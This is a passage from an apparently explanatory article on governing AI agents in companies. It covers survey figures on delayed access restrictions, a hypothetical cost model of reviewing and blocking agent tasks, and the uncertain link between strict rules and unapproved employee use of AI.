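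Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies delay restricting an agent's access because "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but seldom do. In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

In the same hypothetical example, suppose each of the 92 newly covered agents needs an hour of review a month, or 1,104 hours a year in total. Each agent also has two legitimate tasks blocked a week, and an employee spends 15 minutes resolving each one, which adds 2,300 hours over 50 working weeks. At $60 an hour, the total cost is about $204,000, two-thirds of it from blocked tasks. The company still makes a net saving of about $127,000 a year with four attempts a year, but it would break even at about 2.5 attempts and lose money at two.

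That estimate leaves out staff who get tired of blocked requests and set up their own agents. If 20 such agents appear, with no rules applied to them and the same rate of attempts per agent, the expected loss rises from $116,000 to $196,000 and the net benefit falls from $127,000 to about $47,000. The company's coverage figure wouldn't change unless the company found these agents.

It is unclear how often strict rules lead employees to use AI without approval. Cybersecurity Insiders argues that bans have this effect, citing the 10% of organisations that prohibit agents and the 23% that report unapproved use. But respondents could choose only one of these answers, so the 23% aren't the organisations with bans. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% reported unapproved AI tools in use, according to Pogorelec, again with no comparison between strict and lenient employers. A company can get better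 evidence by checking whether traffic to personal AI accounts rises in the weeks after it enforces a new rule.
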